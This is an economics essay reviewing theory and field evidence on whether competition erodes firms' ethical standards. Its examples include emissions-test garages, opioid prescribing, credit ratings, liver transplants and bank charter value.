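Suppose W(a) = 2√a, so that W′(a) = 1/√a, with α = 1, c′ = 0.3 and φ′ = 0.2. The condition becomes 1/√a = 0.5, which gives a = 4 at any intensity of competition.

The same example shows how two effects of competition cancel. Suppose the firm's unit cost is 8 and the elasticity of demand for its own product, ignoring the minus sign, is 5. This elasticity is much higher than those for oil because these customers can switch to a rival instead of doing without. In a market of identical firms where everyone buys from one of them, each firm's Lerner index is 1 divided by this elasticity, or 0.2, so the price is 10.

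If the firm now raises *a* by 0.1 without cutting its price, customers react as if the price had gone up by 0.02 euros, or 0.2%. About 1% of them leave, and the firm loses 2 euros of profit on each, or 0.02 euros per original customer.

If competition increases until the elasticity is 10, the price drops to about 8.89 and the margin to 0.89. The same ethical improvement now drives away 2.25% of customers, more than twice as many as before, but the firm loses less than half as much profit on each. The loss is again 0.02 per original customer. Adding the 0.03 of extra production cost gives 0.05 in both cases, which is exactly what the improvement is worth to the owner.

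Dewatripont and Tirole find the same condition when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, when they quietly collude to keep prices high, and when customers have to search for offers. One exception is when a firm sells cleaner and dirtier versions of a product to different customers, in which case competition can raise or lower standards.

The ethical level can still be low under this result. An owner with an α of 0.1 chooses an a of only 0.04, whether she has one rival or fifty. For this reason, Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, object to using the result to defend markets. They argue that it can't show that markets do better than other institutions without some standard for how ethical firms ought to be.

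The result also concerns harm per unit, not total harm. Competition lowers prices, so people may buy more, and total harm can rise even if every firm keeps its standards. Whether it rises depends on what the new customers would have done otherwise. Someone who starts buying ordinary electricity may have used less energy before, or may have burned wood or coal.

### Fixed prices

The irrelevance result rests on three assumptions: the firm can adjust its price, the owner's concern grows in proportion to sales, and the cost of ethical behaviour does too. The first fails whenever someone else sets the price, as governments often do for doctors, notaries and taxi drivers. Dewatripont and Tirole (2019), in *Incentives and Ethics*, add franchises whose prices the parent company sets, apps whose prices a platform caps, and free online services. A free service cannot compete by cutting its price,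 so if its users want something harmful, supplying it may be the easiest way to attract them.

With a fixed price, a more ethical firm can't compensate its customers, and some of them leave. The condition in a market of identical firms becomes

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a) × elasticity × Lerner index

When firms set their own prices, the elasticity and the Lerner index multiply to 1 and disappear. Now suppose a regulator holds the margin at 0.2 of the price. With an elasticity of 5, the right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.2 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and a is still 4. With an elasticity of 10 it is 0.7, and a falls to about 2. (If the regulator held the price at 10 instead of fixing the margin, lower standards would also reduce costs and widen the margin, and a would fall to about 1.4.)

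A higher fee has the same effect as stronger competition. If the elasticity stays at 5 but the margin doubles to 0.4, the value of a again falls to about 2, because each patient a strict doctor turns away is worth twice as much. A regulator who raises fees hoping doctors will feel able to refuse unsuitable prescriptions could therefore make the problem worse.

Dewatripont and Tirole mention a French example. Until the mid-1990s, doctors there had no financial reason to prescribe cheap generic drugs instead of branded ones, which many patients preferred and the social security system paid for. Generics had about 2% of the market. After a reform rewarded doctors for prescribing generics, their share grew, especially among general practitioners, whose patients are more loyal than specialists' patients. This fits the theory, since loyal patients are less likely to leave a doctor who disappoints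 them, but general practitioners and specialists differ in many other ways.

If customers prefer ethical suppliers, φ′ is negative and the predictions reverse. Firms that can't compete on price compete by being more ethical, so stronger competition raises standards.

### Firms that have to break even

A firm may also be unable to cut its price without losing money. Suppose the firm in the example has a rival whose owner has an α of 0.5 and therefore chooses an ethical level of 1. The first firm's ethical level of 4 adds 0.9 to its unit cost and makes its product worth 0.6 less to customers, which puts it at a disadvantage of 1.5 per unit. While the rival's margin is above 1.5, the first firm can offer customers an equally good deal and still make a profit. Once competition pushes that margin below 1.5, the first firm can match the rival's offer only by selling at a loss.

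A rich owner who cares about total harm might accept the loss, because every customer she keeps is one her rival doesn't serve at a lower standard. The 2019 paper finds that when two firms can set their prices freely, the more ethical one can end up with more customers, since it cuts its price to win them from the other. But an owner who can't finance losses has to lower her standards or give up customers. Dewatripont and Tirole find that as competition becomes very intense, all firms converge on the standards of the least ethical one, provided that customers want lax standards. In this example, both firms end up at 1.

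Non-profits are in a similar position, since they have to cover their costs. In a market made up only of non-profits, each chooses the ethical standard that is best for society. If a single profit-seeking firm enters and competition is intense, the others lower their standards to match, because a strict hospital protects nobody if all its patients leave for a lax one. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore suggest shielding non-profits from profit-seeking competitors rather than weakening competition in general.

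Ponthière and Stevens show that the same pressure exists when customers prefer ethical suppliers. In their example, only one of two firms has an owner with a conscience. When competition is weak, that firm's ethical level is 1.75 and the other's is 1. As competition gets stronger, the first firm's profit eventually reaches zero, and further competition lowers its ethical level to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11. The second firm stays at 1, the level that customers are willing to pay for. Competition removes nearly all the effect of the first owner's conscience but none of the effect of the customers' preferences. Workers and investors who accept less money from an ethical firm also keep their influence, because they lower its costs.

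Ponthière and Stevens write that markets drive out highly ethical suppliers, but in their example the ethical firm stays in business and gives up most of its extra ethics, which is closer to the erosion claim. They also think that the need to break even makes the irrelevance result of limited relevance to real economies. Theory alone can't determine how much that need matters, because it depends on how many firms are close to breaking even, like the subcontractors in Shleifer's account, and how many earn comfortable profits, like Nike.

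Dewatripont and Tirole argue that the break-even constraint reconciles the irrelevance result with Shleifer, but it does so only partly. Shleifer's workshop owner becomes less ethical well before he runs out of money, because his scruples cost him a growing share of a shrinking income. Dewatripont and Tirole keep α fixed however poor the owner becomes. If lower income reduced α from 1 to 0.5, a would fall from 4 to 1 in the example, even if the firm still made a profit. Shleifer's assumption seems more realistic for a family workshop, but it is less convincing for a large listed company, because each shareholder's income usually depends on many other firms as well.

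The economist William Baumol argued in 1991 that perfect competition leaves firms no room for voluntary good works. He did not regret this, because he thought society as a whole should choose its ethical goals, and he called the idea of firms choosing them "a rather frightening proposition". For Baumol, a responsible company was one that did not try to undermine regulation, and perhaps even helped design it.

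### Scruples and costs that don't grow with sales

The second assumption, that concern grows in proportion to sales, means that a factory owner minds two tonnes of pollution twice as much as one. But some people object to an act itself, whatever its scale. An owner might be ashamed to employ any children, and feel almost as bad about employing ten as a thousand. Avoiding child labour costs her more as she produces more, but her shame barely grows, so she is more tempted to use it when her firm is larger.

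With such an owner, competition matters through its effect on each firm's output. Suppose an owner who objects to the act itself currently chooses an a of 4. If new rivals enter and halve her firm's sales, a rises to 16. If the authorities break up a cartel and the firm's sales double as prices fall, a drops to 1. Both changes make the market more competitive, but they move a in opposite directions. An owner who follows Kant, acting as she would want all her competitors to act, chooses the highest standard regardless of competition.

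The third assumption, that the cost of ethical behaviour is proportional to output, fits cleaner fuel or higher wages, but not a safety study that costs the same whether the firm goes on to sell a hundred units or a million. Suppose the firm sells 100 units, and each increase of 1 in a costs a fixed 30 instead of 0.3 per unit sold. The cost is initially the same, since 30 spread over 100 units is 0.3. But if new rivals halve the firm's sales, the cost per unit doubles to 0.6, and a falls from 4 to about 1.6. If its sales double instead, a rises to about 8. Fixed costs therefore lead to higher standards in larger firms, which is the opposite of the effect of a scruple about the act itself.

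Dewatripont and Tirole note that neither problem arises if firms are identical, everyone buys from one of them and their number stays the same. Stronger competition then leaves each firm's sales unchanged. The condition also holds whatever the firms' production costs, if being ethical makes the product less attractive but adds nothing to those costs. A doctor who refuses an unsuitable prescription is close to this case, since refusing takes little more time than agreeing.

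Restraint that delays a product is harder to fit into the model, in which all firms choose once and at the same time. A company that delays a product for six months to test it can't keep its customers by cutting the price, because it has nothing to sell them yet. Competition directly affects how much the company loses by waiting, because the loss depends on whether a rival releases a product first. An AI developer that postpones a release faces this kind of loss.

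### Customers who can't tell firms apart

Customers in the basic model know how ethical each firm is. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume that they know only the average for the industry. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, for example, damaged the reputation of other car makers too. If one of n firms raises its ethical level by 1, the average rises by only 1/n, and customers respond only to that. The condition becomes

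αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)/n

If customers want ethical products, standards fall as the number of firms grows, because each firm pays the full cost of its own improvement but shares the reward with its rivals. If customers want lax standards, standards rise with the number of firms, because a lax firm attracts little extra business. The table uses the numbers from the earlier example and adds a second group of customers, who would pay 0.05 more for each one-unit increase in the ethical level.

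| | Customers want laxity (φ′ = 0.2) | Customers want ethics (φ′ = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| **Free prices, elasticity rises from 5 to 10** | a stays at 4 | a stays at 16 |
| **Margin fixed at 0.2, elasticity rises from 5 to 10** | a falls from 4 to 2 | a rises from 16 to 25 |
| **Customers see only the average, one firm becomes ten** | a rises from 4 to 9.8 | a falls from 16 to 11.5 |

Incomplete information alone doesn't produce this effect. Dewatripont and Tirole considered customers who only sometimes find out about a firm's conduct, for instance through a scandal in the press. This weakens the firm's incentive to please ethical customers, but by the same amount however intense the competition is. Baland and Ferroni reach a different result because, in their model, each firm's conduct becomes harder to observe as the industry grows.

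That is plausible for clothing factories or coffee growers, because few shoppers could name one. It is less plausible for firms with well-known brands, or where a trustworthy label certifies individual producers. The case in which more firms lead to higher standards is also doubtful, because people who want a lax supplier have a good reason to find out which suppliers are lax. For example, a patient looking for opioids usually cares more about a particular doctor's prescribing habits than about the average across the profession.

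Their result is also about the number of firms, so standards don't change if the same ten firms start competing harder for each other's customers. Cooperating on prices doesn't raise standards either, since customers still can't tell the firms apart. Shared ownership does raise them when customers want ethical products, because firms that own parts of each other benefit when the whole industry's reputation improves.

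Ponthière and Stevens raise a different doubt, that customers may care more about ethics than their purchases show. They cite a German survey in which many people were concerned about farm animal welfare but unwilling to pay more for it. If so, standards would be lower than customers really want. But this would support the erosion claim only if stronger competition also widened the gap between what people value and what they buy.

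### Competing to be cleaner

In some models, competition makes products cleaner even when the owners care only about profit. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) describes two equally good car makers whose customers will pay extra for a car that pollutes less. One of them can invest in research on cleaner cars. If the research succeeds, the firm takes the whole market. Otherwise, it keeps competing with an equal. Suppose success would earn it 100. If the two firms cooperate closely on prices, the firm still earns 50 after failing, so success adds only 50. If they compete fiercely, it earns nothing after failing, so success adds the full 100, and in the model the firm invests twice as much.

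The researchers tested this with patents from 7,060 car-industry firms in 25 countries, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. Firms shifted towards clean patents when people in their main markets became more concerned about the environment, and the shift was larger where competition was stronger. The researchers estimated that realistic increases in both concern and competition would boost clean innovation about as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices worldwide.

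This doesn't contradict the irrelevance result, since these firms are trying to escape competition by offering something customers want. It isn't restraint either, because a firm that develops a cleaner car for profit gives nothing up. Even with cleaner cars, total pollution in the model can rise if clean innovation is expensive or customers care little about it, because competition also makes cars cheaper and people buy more of them.

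## Field evidence on competition and corporate misconduct

In theory, the effect of competition on standards depends on what customers want and on whether firms can adjust their prices. This is hard to test on real companies. Firms hide misconduct, so researchers have to look for traces of it, such as a garage where suspiciously many old cars pass their emissions tests. Firms also choose where to do business, and places with many rivals differ from places with few in other ways that may affect conduct.

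### Garages that test car emissions

New York State requires regular emissions tests, which drivers get at private garages. The state fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers with a cheaper test, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. Garages make most of their money from later repairs and servicing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

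"Customer-Driven Misconduct" analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After adjustment for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area, each extra rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. About 7% of cars failed, so that is slightly over 1% fewer failures per extra rival. The increase for the first rival seems to have been about three times this average.

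The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes beforehand, but this also resets several of the computer's self-checks, and the car fails if too many are incomplete. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so the trick works better on older cars. For each extra rival, the pass rate of the older cars was 0.25 points higher, while that of the newer cars hardly differed. This looks like cheating, but older cars also fail more often, so anything that affects failures would show up more strongly among them.

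Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These garages have no customers to lose, so no reason to respond to rivals. As expected, their pass rate did not rise with the number of garages nearby, but it fell by about 0.8 points per nearby garage, nine times the size of the main effect and in the opposite direction. Areas with many garages probably differ from others in some way that the adjustments missed. If that difference also affects ordinary cars, the true effect of competition is larger than the estimate. However, these 442 garages did only 0.5% of the tests, and their vehicles may be unusual.

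New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Around 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year, so presumably many were desperate for customers. Luxury cars got no extra leniency where there were more rivals, and their owners were less likely than other drivers to switch garages. Both results fit the idea that garages cheat to avoid losing business. Theory also predicts that a higher fixed fee lowers standards, but garages on either side of the border between the two price zones showed no clear difference in how they responded to rivals, perhaps because so little of the profit comes from the test.

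Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. Earlier research, mostly on an older test that was easier to cheat on, suggested that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. If the same were true here, there would have been roughly 0.5 to 2 million fraudulent passes, and the 39,000 would be 2–8% of them. Drivers can travel further than two blocks to find a lenient garage, so competition probably explains more of the cheating than this. Still, strict garages can stay in business near rivals. Among garages with a rival nearby, 9.1% were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 10.9% of garages without one.

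The pollution from these passes could be large, because the worst 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions. The researchers suggest that the extra passes added as much pollution as a million average cars, but this estimate assumes that all of the cars involved were among the dirtiest. They caution that their results are not definitive evidence of cause and effect, since garages choose where to open.

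### Doctors whose patients want opioids

Nurse practitioners are nurses with a graduate degree who can provide much of the same care as a general practitioner (GP). Between 2006 and 2018, 16 American states allowed them to prescribe controlled drugs, including opioids, without a doctor's involvement. Currie, Li and Schnell (2023), in *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, treated these reforms as a sudden increase in competition for GPs. Insurers and the government set most fees in advance, so doctors can't keep patients by charging less, but they can be more willing to prescribe what patients ask for.

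The paper's January 2026 revision compares 11 states that changed their laws between 2009 and 2015 with other states over the same years. After the change, the average GP wrote 24 more opioid prescriptions a year, an increase of 8.6%. Prescriptions for controlled anti-anxiety drugs rose by 6.9%. GPs also became 12.7% more likely to prescribe an opioid and a benzodiazepine (a sedative) to the same patient on the same day. Official guidelines strongly discourage this because the combination can stop a person's breathing. Almost all of GPs' extra opioid prescriptions went to people who had not received an opioid in the previous six months.

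A shift of patients from GPs to nurse practitioners would have reduced GPs' prescribing, so it does not explain the increase. The increase was larger in counties that already had many nurse practitioners per GP. GPs did not prescribe more of the drugs unaffected by the new laws, such as antidepressants, and they had fewer office visits with patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. This makes it unlikely that GPs were simply seeing more patients or spending longer with each one.

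Total opioid prescriptions rose by about 38 per 1,000 people, of which GPs wrote 21 and nurse practitioners 2. Other prescribers account for the remaining 40% or so of the increase, which fits less well with competition as the explanation. Some of them also compete with nurse practitioners, such as surgeons whose patients could choose pain management instead of an operation. But an increase this broad could also mean that something else was pushing up prescriptions in those states. The estimate for GPs is also fairly imprecise (p = 0.046), though it doesn't depend on any single state.

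Deaths involving prescription opioids rose by about 10 per million people a year, or 21.8%. This is nearly three times the percentage increase in opioid prescriptions. It amounts to one death for every 4,000 extra prescriptions, compared with a national average of one for every 16,000. Currie and colleagues argue that people who get opioids only because their doctor has become more lenient may be at higher risk than the average patient. The additional sedatives could also have caused some of the deaths. Another study's estimate of the risk from a single prescription gives about the same rate, if the risk builds steadily over time. The direction of the effect on deaths is more certain than its size.

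The law professor McMichael reached the opposite conclusion about prescribing, arguing that giving nurse practitioners full independence reduced opioid prescribing by physicians between 2011 and 2018. Currie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between the two analyses. Their data start in 2006, so they have several years of prescriptions before the earliest reforms they study, whereas data that start in 2011 can't show what happened before a reform in 2009 or 2010. This is a reason to prefer their result, but opposite findings from two studies of similar laws should reduce confidence in either.

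Doctors elsewhere also seem more accommodating when they have more reason to attract patients. Brekke and colleagues (2019), cited by Currie and colleagues, found that the same Norwegian doctors were more likely to certify sick leave when they worked at practices with stronger incentives to attract patients.

### Rating agencies and the companies that pay them

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use the grades for free. The companies that borrow pay for them, and want high grades because those make borrowing cheaper. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded either.

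Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit rating business. A third agency, Fitch, then expanded, partly by taking over smaller agencies. In the typical industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings*, used the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others.

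When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was 14 percentage points higher, its established rivals rated about one company in five a step higher, for example A instead of A−. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduced this to one in nine, which was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, the effect was about one in 17.

The higher grades might have been deserved, so the researchers also checked which companies later defaulted. Companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with good ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Accounting figures such as debt and profit predicted defaults equally well in both cases, which suggests that the ratings had become less informative, not that defaults had become harder to predict. Only about 190 of the 18,651 yearly observations were followed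 by a default, so both ratios are rough.

The main threat to this study is that Fitch chose where to expand. It might have grown fastest in industries its rivals were already neglecting. That could explain less accurate ratings, but it doesn't obviously explain higher ones. Becker and Milbourn also found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or demand for debt, so Fitch doesn't seem to have expanded into booming industries where companies deserved better ratings.

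Unlike New York's garages, rating agencies can change their fees, so Dewatripont and Tirole's basic model would predict no change in their standards. Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation that a reputation for accuracy pays off only through future profits, which competition reduces. A misleading rating may also take ten or twenty years to expose, because many bonds last that long. The study covers only corporate debt, so it provides little evidence about the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, a market where Fitch was already a major competitor.

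### Transplant centres competing for livers

Until March 2002, American patients in intensive care ranked above all other patients on the liver transplant waiting list. Hospitals decided who needed intensive care, which gave them an opportunity to cheat. At the University of Illinois, some supposed intensive care patients reportedly spent weekends at home, and one was reportedly at a restaurant when a liver became available. The university later paid a $2 million penalty.

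The new rules ranked patients by blood tests instead, which are much harder to manipulate. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) compares the year before the change with the year after. If centres had been putting patients in intensive care to get them livers, intensive care admissions should have fallen after the change, and fallen most where several centres drew on the same local supply.

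| Share of liver recipients who came from intensive care | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Areas with one centre** | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| **Areas with several centres** | 26.8% | 14.1% |

For each extra centre in an area, the share in intensive care fell by a further 3.6 percentage points. Before the change, intensive care patients who received livers were healthier in areas with several centres than in areas with one, and this difference disappeared afterwards. Meanwhile, the average recipient across the country became slightly sicker, so better health can't explain the fall in intensive care. Scanlon and colleagues (2004) had found a similar pattern for hearts, where the link between the number of centres and urgent listings disappeared once the rules became less subjective.

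Snyder warns against reading his result as causal, since areas with several centres differ in other ways. They tend to be big cities, for instance, and a large transplant programme might use intensive care more freely even without a rival. The result changed little when he adjusted for the number of transplants, the scarcity of livers and the prestige of the hospitals.

The cheating seems to have done little harm to patients overall. Snyder found no sign that livers had gone to the wrong people, probably because each centre moved its own sickest patients up the list and the effects cancelled out. The replaceability claim is almost literally true in this market, because the number of livers is fixed. If one centre had refused to cheat, its patients would have lost their places on the list and the livers would have gone to its rivals' patients. The new rules solved the problem for all the centres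 at once by removing their discretion.

### Harm that customers can't see

Car buyers can't see or smell how much nitrogen oxide a diesel engine emits. Volkswagen took advantage of this by installing devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the engine ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that got around such devices by using emissions measured in normal driving. The researchers measured competition by the carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead, and found that fiercer competition was associated with more cheating.

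The researchers controlled for prices, vehicle characteristics and the strictness of the emission standards. But carmakers choose which kinds of car to sell, and the popular kinds, which have the most rivals, might also be the hardest to make clean. Carmakers set their own prices, so this result, like the one for credit ratings, is not what the basic model predicts. It fits better with Shleifer's view that firms under pressure look for ways to cut costs.

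Buyers can't see a car's emissions, but they notice what the carmaker sacrifices to reduce them. Large diesel cars need a tank of fluid to clean their exhaust, and the tank takes up boot space. According to a European antitrust case, three German carmakers agreed to keep these tanks small. A car with a smaller tank uses less fluid between its yearly services, so it pollutes more. Here the carmakers polluted more by cooperating, so weaker competition doesn't guarantee restraint.

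Tax avoidance is also invisible to most customers, and the public bears the cost. Cai and Liu (2009), whose work Bennett and colleagues cite, linked stronger competition to more tax avoidance among Chinese manufacturers. The only obvious reason for customers to prefer a firm that avoided tax was that it could charge them less.

### Customers who reward better conduct

Currie and colleagues argue that competition moves doctors towards whatever their least loyal patients want. This means more opioid prescribing, but it should mean fewer unnecessary caesareans, which some doctors favour because they are quick and pay well. They cite Markowitz and colleagues (2017) and Cooper and colleagues (2025) as evidence that stronger competition can make treatment less intensive. In England, Gravelle and colleagues (2019) found that when the number of local GPs increased, patients were more satisfied and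 some measures of clinical quality improved slightly.

Stock analysts are a useful comparison for rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who found that competition among analysts had good effects. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, not by the companies they write about, so their customers want accuracy. But investors also find out within months whether an analyst was right, so it is hard to tell whether the source of the money or the speed of the feedback matters more.

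Ratings of insurance companies are a more awkward case, because Doherty and colleagues (2008) found that they became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best at modest levels of competition, which could explain why a second agency helped in one market and a third did damage in another. With only one example of each, this explanation is little more than a guess.

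In most of these examples, the better conduct benefits customers, so it is good service rather than restraint. Whether competition also makes firms more considerate towards outsiders depends on how much customers care about those outsiders and how much they can find out about the firm's behaviour.

Caroline Flammer's *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015) examines large cuts in American import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, which exposed some manufacturers to much more foreign competition. Those companies increased their social responsibility efforts compared with manufacturers that kept their protection. Flammer concluded that they were trying to distinguish themselves from foreign rivals.

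Tariff cuts are a better source of variation in competition than the number of garages on a street, because no single company decides them. But Flammer measured responsibility with ratings, which are weaker evidence than a count of deaths or a measurement of pollution. Companies get credit in ratings for policies and programmes, which they can adopt without changing what their factories emit. A company trying to impress customers also has good reason to start with the improvements they will notice. It can also improve its record just by selling a dirty plant.

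A higher rating could still reflect a real reduction in harm, and pollution data are also imperfect because American factories report their own toxic releases. The best test would combine the tariff cuts Flammer studied with pollution measurements from the same companies. If their ratings rose while their emissions per unit of output stayed the same, competition would have improved their image without improving their conduct.

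### How the results compare

| Setting | What customers want | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Emissions tests in New York** | A pass | Worse: pass rate 0.089 points higher per nearby rival |
| **GPs in 11 American states** | Often opioids or sedatives | Worse: 8.6% more opioid prescriptions per GP |
| **Corporate credit ratings** | A high grade | Worse: one company in five to nine rated a step higher |
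| **Liver transplants** | A liver sooner | Worse: 3.6 points more misuse of intensive care per extra centre |
| **Diesel cars** | Cannot see the emissions | Worse: more cheating on emissions |
| **GPs in England** | Good care | Better: slight improvement in some measures of quality |
| **American manufacturers after tariff cuts** | Possibly a responsible supplier | Better: more social responsibility, as measured by ratings |

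Customers' preferences predict fairly well whether competition improves or worsens conduct. Conduct got worse in all four markets where customers wanted laxity. In three of them, firms could not compete on price because New York fixes the test fee, insurers and the government set doctors' fees, and nobody can bid for a donor liver. Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to lower standards under these conditions. The evidence from credit ratings and diesel cars suggests that standards can also fall where firms set their own prices, but other explanations are harder to rule out in both cases.

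The table can't show how often competition makes firms behave worse, because researchers tend to study markets where they suspect cheating, and a study that finds nothing is less likely to attract attention. The effect sizes are also hard to compare, because one extra garage is a much smaller change than a new profession gaining the right to prescribe. None of these researchers compared fixed and free prices within the same industry, which would be the most direct test of the theory. A state that stopped fixing the price of emissions tests would make that test possible, if strict garages could then keep their customers by charging less.

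## Whether profitable market power makes firms safer

Becker and Milbourn explain inflated credit ratings by arguing that a good reputation is worth protecting only if future sales will be profitable. The same reasoning can be applied to safety. A firm can lose its licence or its customers after a disaster, and that is a bigger loss for a firm that expects large profits than for one that barely covers its costs. If so, high prices in a market with few rivals may make the public somewhat safer.

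### How future profits discourage risk

A firm's charter value is the value today of the future profits it would lose if it had to close. The name comes from banking, where a charter is a licence to operate. Suppose a firm's owners have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a profit of 1 next year at 0.9 now, and the same profit a year later at 0.81. If the firm earns 10 every year, its charter value is 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90.

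The firm can cut corners this year, for example by skipping maintenance. This saves 5 but adds a 4% chance of a disaster that closes the firm for good. The expected loss is 4% of 90, or 3.6, so the firm cuts corners. If it earned 20 a year, its future profits would be worth 180 and the expected loss would be 7.2, so it would do the maintenance. In general, owners who care only about profit stay careful if

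saving ≤ added chance of closure × yearly profit × δ / (1 − δ)

where δ is the discount factor. In this example, the firm becomes careful once its yearly profit reaches about 14.

As the table shows, a firm's profit is not enough to predict what it will do. A firm may earn 20 only because its plant is twice as large, in which case skipping maintenance may also save twice as much. The person deciding may also care less about the future than the owners do, perhaps because he expects to leave soon.

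| | Saving now | Value of future profits | Expected loss | Cuts corners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit of 10** | 5 | 90 | 3.6 | Yes |
| **Profit of 20 from wider margins** | 5 | 180 | 7.2 | No |
| **Profit of 20 from a plant twice as large** | 10 | 180 | 7.2 | Yes |
| **Profit of 20, discount factor of 0.8** | 5 | 80 | 3.2 | Yes |

Slack profit works differently because managers can spend it on dividends or a new headquarters as easily as on maintenance. A drug maker whose only patent expires next year has plenty of slack but little charter value, while a young company with a valuable licence may have little slack but high charter value. An AI developer with a long lead over its rivals has slack mostly in the form of time. If slack makes firms safer, a windfall should reduce accidents even when the firm's prospects stay the same.

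### Banks that gamble with insured deposits

Economists have studied charter value mostly in banks, whose owners are unusually tempted to take risks. The owners keep the gain if risky loans pay off, but depositors or the government's deposit insurance bear much of the loss if the loans fail. Insured depositors also have little reason to check what the bank is doing.

American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, until serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had caused these problems by reducing the value of bank charters, which led banks to buy riskier assets and hold less capital, the owners' own money in the bank. According to Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Keeley found a direct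 relationship between reforms that increased competition, falling charter values and more bank failures. They put the losses from the savings and loan crisis of that period at $180 billion, or 3.2% of American GDP. But the 1980s also brought very high interest rates and regional slumps, so it is hard to know how much of the damage competition caused.

Hellmann and colleagues also modelled the mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe loans earn 10%, while risky loans have a 90% chance of earning 13% and a 10% chance of losing 20%, for an average return of 9.7%. When depositors seldom switch banks, the bank pays them 5% and earns 5 on every 100 of deposits by making safe loans. Risky loans would earn it 8 with a 90% chance and nothing otherwise, because the insurer pays the depositors if the loans fail. That averages 7.2, which is 2.2 more than safe loans earn this year. But risky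 loans also bring a 10% chance of losing future profits worth 45, an expected loss of 4.5, so the bank makes safe loans.

Now suppose competition for deposits pushes the interest rate up to 8%. The bank earns only 2 from safe loans and 4.5 from risky ones, so gambling adds 2.5. Its future profits have shrunk to 18, a tenth of which is 1.8. The bank now gambles because it has less to lose, even though the risky loans are no better than before.

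The usual remedy is to make owners put more of their own money into the bank, so that they share the losses. Hellmann and colleagues found that this can backfire. Capital is expensive, so a higher requirement reduces the bank's profit every year and with it the charter value. If the owners are patient enough, the lower charter value outweighs the effect of sharing losses, and the requirement makes gambling more attractive. They therefore favoured combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. Under a ceiling, however, savers may earn less, and banks may compete for them with gifts and extra branches, which uses up some of the profit that was supposed to keep the banks careful.

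### Why more competition can also make banks safer

Boyd and de Nicoló's *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) calls the evidence on bank competition "mixed" and argues that market power can also increase risk. Banks with few rivals charge more interest on loans. A business that owes more interest keeps less of the profit from a safe project, so it has more reason to try a risky one and leave the bank with the loss if it fails. On this account, competition makes borrowers more careful by lowering interest rates.

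Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) pointed out that higher loan rates also give the bank more income from borrowers who repay, which helps cover its losses on the others. In their model, the chance of bank failure can follow a U-shape as the number of banks grows. Adding banks to a very concentrated market reduces failures at first, because borrowers take fewer risks. As more banks enter, margins become too thin to absorb losses, and failures increase. Because the model can fit evidence in either direction, it is hard to test without knowing where a given market lies on the curve.

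Competition can also make a bank more careful and still more likely to fail. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner margins bring banks closer to failure. Banks may respond by choosing safer loans, but the lost profit raises their risk of failure more than the safer loans reduce it. If banks behave this way, a rise in failures isn't evidence that competition eroded their restraint.

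Comparing competitive and uncompetitive places doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because a booming town both attracts new banks and needs more credit. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The effects of banking competition on growth and financial stability*, avoided this problem by using a nineteenth-century American law that required twice as much equity to open a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. Towns just above and just below the threshold should otherwise have been much alike, but new banks needed less capital to enter the smaller ones.

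Carlson and colleagues found that banks in the towns that were easier to enter lent more, and that the local economy grew. These banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. This is the best evidence that competition makes banks riskier, because the law, rather than the banks' own choices, made some towns easier to enter. It also comes from decades before federal deposit insurance, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on insured depositors. But a town might reasonably accept a few more bank failures in exchange for faster growth.

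### Airlines and nuclear plants

Passengers can't check how well an airline maintains its aircraft, but they hear about crashes. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had higher rates of accidents and less serious incidents, especially the smaller airlines. Either slack or charter value could explain this. The stronger result for smaller airlines points towards slack, because those airlines probably find it harder to borrow in a bad year.

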